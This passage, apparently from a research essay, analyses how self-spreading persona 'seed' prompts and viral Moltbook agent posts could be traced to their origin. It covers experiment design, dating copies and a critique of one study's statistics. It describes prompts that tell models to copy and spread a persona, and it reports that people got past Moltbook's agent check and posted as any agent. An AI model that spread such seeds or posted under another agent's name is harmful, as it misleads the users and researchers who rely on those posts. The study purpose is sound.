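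Lopez suspects that users can fairly easily get a spiral persona from almost any model, and that GPT-4o was nearly alone in producing them unprompted. Both would make sense if the models already had the tendency and GPT-4o had it most strongly. But her evidence can't rule out that the persona comes from the material users supply, because those who set out to get a spiral persona usually give the model plenty of it.

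Refusals don't settle the question either. Sonnet 4.6 rejected texts that told it to copy them, but it might have been able to play the characters they described.

The answer may also differ from one feature to another. A prompt could include Lantern's name and garden but trigger a mystical tone that it never mentions. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found a similar difference between two features of the same output. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality, and differences between models 41%. For the quantity of output, prompts explained only 4% of the variation, while models explained 51% and differences between repeated runs explained 34%. Researchers testing personas therefore need to score several features separately and run each prompt many times.

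### An experiment with several seeds and several models

To test the two accounts, researchers could run the same set of seeds in several models. They would first remove any instructions to copy or spread the text, since some models refuse these regardless of the persona. Every conversation would start in a new chat, without memory or web search, and use the same scripted user messages. Some conversations would have no seed, and others would start with an ordinary prompt of similar length. Raters who didn't know the seed or model would score each conversation, and the researchers would count refusals separately.

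The table uses invented numbers to show what each account predicts in its purest form. Both seeds describe a newly awakened machine, but only one mentions spirals. Model X tends to write about spirals once it takes on such a character, and model Y does not. Each figure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot brings up spirals.

| Starting text | Prompt carries persona: X | Prompt carries persona: Y | Prompt triggers persona: X | Prompt triggers persona: Y |
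|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Seed that mentions spirals | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Seed that doesn't mention spirals | 2% | 2% | 80% | 5% |

If the persona comes from the prompt, switching seed prompts changes the result by 78 percentage points and switching models has no effect. If the prompt only triggers the persona, switching seed prompts has no effect and switching models changes the result by 75 points.

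Real results would probably fall in between. Suppose the seed with spirals scores 80% in X and 60% in Y, while the other seed scores 50% in X and 10% in Y. Switching seeds then changes the score by 30 points in X and 50 in Y, or 40 on average. Switching models changes it by 20 points with the first seed and 40 with the second, or 30 on average, so both the seed and the model would matter. With 100 conversations for each combination, a true rate of 50% usually gives a result between 40% and 60%, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

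The conversations without a seed are an essential baseline. If model X brought up spirals in 75% of them, a score of 80% with a seed would be little evidence that the seed did anything. A model like GPT-4o could well have a high baseline, if Lopez is right that it produced spiral personas unprompted.

A further condition could test the training-data route. The researchers would choose a persona whose spore became public on a known date and, with its owner's consent, give each model only the persona's name, as in "You are Sydney". If models trained after that date reproduced private details from the spore and earlier models didn't, the details probably came from training data. A model that was guessing might match the spore's mystical tone, but it would be unlikely to produce the same specific details, such as a lighthouse.

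## What can be shown about a prompt's origin and author

To test whether a model learned a persona from its training data, a researcher needs to know when the persona's text first appeared. The oldest copy in a collection shows only that the text existed by that date. Someone may have written it weeks earlier, somewhere researchers cannot search.

### Missing copies

Many seeds probably start in a private chat. A user asks a chatbot for a prompt, edits the answer, tries it out and sends it to a friend, who posts it. Anyone who collects public posts will then mistake the friend for the author.

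Deletion can have the same effect. If the author posts a seed on Reddit and deletes it a week later, the oldest remaining copy belongs to someone who copied it before then. Edits are harder to notice, because a forum may show the new text under the original date. Suppose a user posts a ten-line seed in April and adds a closing line in June. A copy from May then looks shortened, although it preserves the April text. If several May copies lack the line, a version of the page archived before June could show whether the line was added later.

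Closed chat servers can make a seed seem to come from the wrong platform. If a seed spends a month on a Discord server that outsiders can't search and then reaches Reddit, it will appear to have started on Reddit.

Even without such a bias, the original is likely to be missing. If one copy in ten survives, and the original is as likely to survive as any other, it has a 90% chance of being lost. In that case, the earliest surviving copy is someone else's.

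### A petition that listed its own ancestors

Email petitions show how much a collection of posted copies can miss, because each copy listed the people who had passed it on. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, studied a 2002–2003 petition against the coming war in Iraq. Each recipient was meant to add their name to the end of the list and send the letter to friends. They found 637 copies with different lists of names in public mailing-list archives. If two copies have the same first 200 names and then differ, the letter's path split after the 200th person.

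Combining the lists should have produced a tree, but people had altered them. Some added politicians' names, others dropped or repeated blocks of names, and one copy mixed the endings of two others. The researchers drew a link wherever one name directly followed another, which gave 19,302 names and 19,784 links. A tree has one fewer link than names, so they had to remove 483 links. They weighted each link by the number of copies that contained it, and a program found the tree with the greatest total weight. Finally, they removed anyone whose links did not lead to a posted copy.

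The finished tree contained 18,119 people and was long and narrow. The median distance from the start was 288 steps, no more than 82 people were at the same distance, and 94% of people had exactly one visible successor. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg compared this with a simulation on a real social network, in which each recipient either ignored the letter or immediately forwarded it to every contact. In the simulated trees, the median distance was 5 steps and the largest group at the same distance had more than 9,000 people.

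The simulation reproduced the real shape only after two changes. People waited very different lengths of time before acting, and nearly all who acted replied to the email's other recipients instead of writing to their own contacts. A group of friends would then sign one after another and produce a single long list.

Golub and Jackson (2010) showed that the way researchers find the letters could produce the same shape. In their simulation, each person who signed sent the letter to 30 new people, each of whom had slightly less than a 1 in 30 chance of signing and sending it on. Golub and Jackson then hid most of each tree, keeping only about 70 randomly chosen copies and everyone listed on them, and discarded any result much smaller or larger than the real tree. The 10,000 trees that remained were close to the real ones in depth, width and number of successors.

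Part of the effect comes from studying only letters that spread widely. *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (Good Authority, 2010) describes such letters as rare survivors, since most fail much earlier. The rest comes from missing copies. Suppose that eight people copy a post, and each of the eight resulting lines of copies has a 5% chance of leaving a copy that a researcher finds. If the researcher finds any copies, there is an 83% chance that they all come from one line, which makes the post look as though only one person copied it.

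Both explanations fit the data, so the shape of the tree can't show which is right. Golub and Jackson chose their figures after a short search for ones that worked, and compared the results with a different petition, about funding for US public broadcasting. Still, their objection also applies to seeds. A long unbranched line in a stemma may mean that people passed the seed along one at a time, or only that most of the branches are lost.

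Only 620 of the 18,119 people in the Iraq tree had posted their copies. The other 97% are known because their names were on the lists. Seeds don't usually have such lists, so a researcher would have no direct evidence of the people who passed a seed on between one post and the next.

Even a complete list of signers wouldn't identify the petition's author, because the first person to sign may not have written the text. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's *Samples of Iraq War Petition* includes a version with instructions to copy the text into a new message instead of forwarding it. Copying the text this way removed the earlier email's record of who sent it and when.

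### Finding the root and its date

The root of a stemma represents the common ancestor of the surviving copies, so finding a copy from a branch that split off earlier moves the root back to the point where that branch joins the others.

The shape of a tree gives some information about its root. *Root estimation in Galton–Watson trees* (Brandenberger, Devroye and Goh, 2022) shows how to make the best guess at the root when a tree grows by the kind of random process Golub and Jackson simulated. But the calculation uses the whole tree, and a collection of seeds will contain only part of one.

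Dates are more useful if changes build up steadily. In that case,

number of changes = rate × (date of the copy − date of the root)

Suppose that copies posted on 10, 20 and 30 April differ from the root text in 4, 6 and 8 places. This is one change every five days, so a straight line through the three copies reaches zero changes on 21 March. A researcher who doesn't know where the root is can try several positions and keep the one that gives the best fit.

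A single rewrite can make the estimate badly wrong. If the third user had a chatbot rework the seed before posting it, and this added 20 changes, the three copies would have 4, 6 and 28 changes. The best-fit line would then reach zero on about 9 April, moving the estimated date by almost three weeks.

Bursts of copying cause a similar problem, because a prompt changes only when people copy it. It may pass through 20 hops in the weekend after a popular post and none in the following month. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's simulation illustrates how uneven the waits can be. Drawing on studies of how quickly people answer messages, they made the probability of a wait of length x proportional to x^(−3/2). If the shortest wait is one minute, half of the people act within four minutes, but one in a hundred waits about a week or longer.

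Biologists have methods that account for branches changing at different speeds, but these need many dated copies. For a small family of seeds, it may be better to give a range of possible dates. The oldest archived copy sets the latest possible date. A reference to a datable event sets the earliest possible date for the passage it appears in. For example, a line about GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT is unlikely to be older than August 2025. But someone could have added that line to an older seed, so it doesn't show when the rest was written.

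### Who started the viral posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Within days, agents were writing about their own consciousness, promoting the mock religion Crustafarianism and declaring humans obsolete. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence that machines were developing their own culture.

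In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated whether people were behind these posts. The first version of the study, dated 7 February, covers 91,792 posts and 22,020 agents. OpenClaw, the program that runs the agents, wakes them at set intervals, which for Moltbook are at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, whereas a person telling it to post would disrupt that rhythm.

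Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting by itself and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and the rest were in between.

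Li then looked for the first post about each of six viral topics. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range. The accounts that first used the phrase "my human" or mentioned secret languages had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

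Four accounts are too few to support this. If each had been picked at random from the accounts that Li could classify, the chance of at least three being irregular would be

4 × 0.368³ × 0.632 + 0.368⁴ ≈ 0.14

Li also stresses that none of the topics started with a clearly regular account, but chance would produce this result 29% of the time. The revised version of 12 February, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents, weakens both findings, because more of its accounts are irregular:

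| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Regular accounts | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Irregular accounts | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Chance that at least three of four are irregular | 14% | 39% |
| Chance that none of four is regular | 29% | 51% |

These chances are rough. In the revised data, regular accounts posted about twice as often as irregular ones, which gave them more opportunities to be first.

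The abstract of the revised version traces four of the six topics to irregular accounts, but the results still list three. Li adds anti-human posts as the fourth because their share of all posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after an outage, when people had to reconnect their agents. But the share for "my human" also fell, to about a quarter of its earlier level, and Li attributes that to a disruption in the topics Moltbook suggests to agents. A fall after the outage is therefore poor evidence that people had been behind a topic.

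Li may also have misidentified the first posts. The search used keywords, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for anti-human posts, which would match many unrelated sentences. The earliest post it found about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Even if a person dictated that post, later ones may not derive from it, because models often write about consciousness without an example to copy.

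### The outage as a check

Li used the outage to test whether irregular posting was a sign of human prompting. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach and returned on 3 February. Li gives the gap as 44 hours, but the times in the study are about 68 hours apart. Every agent then needed a person to reconnect it. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that irregular accounts had people readily available.

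A simpler explanation is that the outage made accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, with 72 hours between the two runs. The gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 2, so Li's method would count it as irregular. The description of the method doesn't mention leaving out the 72-hour gap. If the gap stayed in, many accounts that posted both before and after the outage would count as irregular, no matter who controlled them.

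One of the revised results fits this explanation. When Li looked only at 3–6 February, a period that excludes the gap, 47.9% of the accounts were regular. Li attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before their human operators did, but writes elsewhere in the same paper that the accounts under human influence came back first.

Other support for the method also disappeared in the revision. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no Twitter followers, and their posts contained more signs of human influence, such as advertising. The revision's larger dataset shows neither pattern, though its content measure is cruder. Li had warned that the first version might still contain errors because it went from data collection to manuscript in less than two weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

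Security research gives better reasons to suspect human involvement. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Li also reports a finding by the news site 404 Media that anyone could post as any agent through the exposed database. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) adds that people could get past the site's test for agents and post with a script. Two spam campaigns did so, at a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. So it is quite plausible that people started some of the viral topics. But if anyone could post as any agent, the name on a post doesn't show who wrote it.

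### The search for chains of copying

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied whether agents on Moltbook were passing texts on to one another. They started with 1.4 million posts and removed the half that mentioned a token from a spam campaign. A keyword search reduced the rest to about 35,000, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified roughly 2,000 of these as apparent attempts to start a chain.

To find copies of these texts, Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for posts that shared links or unusual names, shared a run of ten words, or had similar meanings. All three searches found essentially the same groups of posts. Even the invitation to post in a particular forum had spread by one hop at most, since they found no sign that anyone had copied it from an agent that had only reposted it.

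They think the seven accounts behind this invitation probably belonged to one person. This is another problem for Li's method, because a script that posts on a schedule looks just like an agent acting on its own. Regular posting shows that a machine controls the timing, but a person may still have written the text.

The researchers describe the search as rough. Its keywords favoured texts that openly asked to be passed on, so it could have missed a text that spread because agents liked it. It also couldn't cover messages and files that agents exchanged elsewhere. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a separate study of Moltbook, found no accounts with lasting influence and no shared references that became established. This is consistent with the lack of long chains, although the study wasn't looking for copied prompts.

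The earliest known copy of a Moltbook post may also depend on which archive is searched. Li's revised collection has 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. The one in *When Agents Talk* runs three days longer but has only about 39,500 accounts, so it appears to be missing thousands. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists another collection that stops on 31 January, after about 44,000 posts. A text missing from one archive may be in another, so researchers who claim to have found the first copy should say which archives they searched.

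### Four claims about origin

Showing that two copies are related is the easiest task. It takes a shared detail that rarely appears in unconnected prompts, such as a strange misspelling, and a check that the copies didn't each get it from a standard text. On Moltbook, "my human" became common partly because the phrase appeared in the site's instructions to agents, so two posts that use it may have nothing else in common.

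Showing that one copy derives from the other is harder, since both may come from a lost third copy. The best evidence is damage that the later copy could only have got from the earlier one, such as a missing ending that only the first site's length limit could have caused. A link or a comment such as "found this on Discord" also helps. Dates can rule out a proposed parent if its text certainly didn't exist when the other copy was made. Even when the parent is clear, the copyist may have added passages from a second source.

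Comparing the surviving copies of a prompt can't establish that one of them is the first, because there may be an earlier copy that nobody has found. A saved chat might show the user developing the prompt over several drafts, or a code repository might record each edit from an empty file onwards. Even then, the user could have pasted in older material. Without such records, a researcher can only call a copy the "earliest known copy".

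Authorship is the hardest to establish because several people and models may have contributed. A user might ask GPT-4o for a seed, change two lines of its answer and give the result to a friend who posts it. The friend owns the account, the user had the idea and the model wrote most of the words. Saying who did what is clearer than naming one author. Moltbook posts can have further contributors, since an agent's owner usually writes its standing instructions and the site suggests topics.

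Evidence of authorship has to come from outside the prompt. The strongest evidence would be the chat service's record of the conversation, with the time and the model's name. A screenshot is easier to fake, and people can misremember where a text came from. Style is weak evidence, because the same model writes for millions of people and some of them imitate it. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote the prompt doesn't help, since it normally has no record of its conversations with other users. If a model picked up a persona in training, there may be no prompt to attribute.

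### Privacy and false accusations

A test of authorship can seem accurate even when most of the accounts it flags are innocent. Suppose that any of 1,000 accounts could have written a seed, and one did. Suppose also that a test flags the true author 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it will flag about ten innocent accounts, so the chance that a flagged account is the author's is only about 9%.

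Some people who might be publicly blamed for a harmful prompt are in a poor position to defend themselves. Lopez began her survey of spiral personas because of users who had become psychotic, and others have grieved for a persona as they would for a person. Even a correct accusation could expose someone to abuse from strangers while they are psychotic or grieving, and they may not have known that the prompt would hurt anyone.

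Removing usernames gives little protection, because anyone can search for a quoted line online and find the post. The details most useful for tracing are also the most revealing. For example, an invented name that links two copies of a spore can also lead a stranger to the spore's owner.

The petition researchers faced a milder form of this problem, since their data consisted of people's names. The project's website, Carleton College's *Tracing Information Flow on a Global Scale Using Internet Chain-Letter Data*, says an ethics board approved the work. The researchers promised to publish no real names or email addresses and to use pseudonyms that were "in no way derived from the actual names". They also asked the public for saved copies of the petitions, including incomplete ones. A similar appeal could fill gaps in a collection of seeds with copies that people agree to share.

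A published stemma of seeds could identify each copy by number and each variant by code, and show only the week of posting. Readers could then follow the argument without seeing the posts, but they couldn't check the transcriptions, and Lopez's survey shows how hard it is to rely on a count that nobody else can examine. A reasonable compromise would be to let a second research team inspect the full texts under a confidentiality agreement.

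Deleted posts need particular care because a poster may have deleted one after recovering from a bad period. An archived copy may still be the best evidence of where a seed came from. The researcher can record that an earlier copy existed, and roughly when, without publishing its text or identifying the person who posted it.
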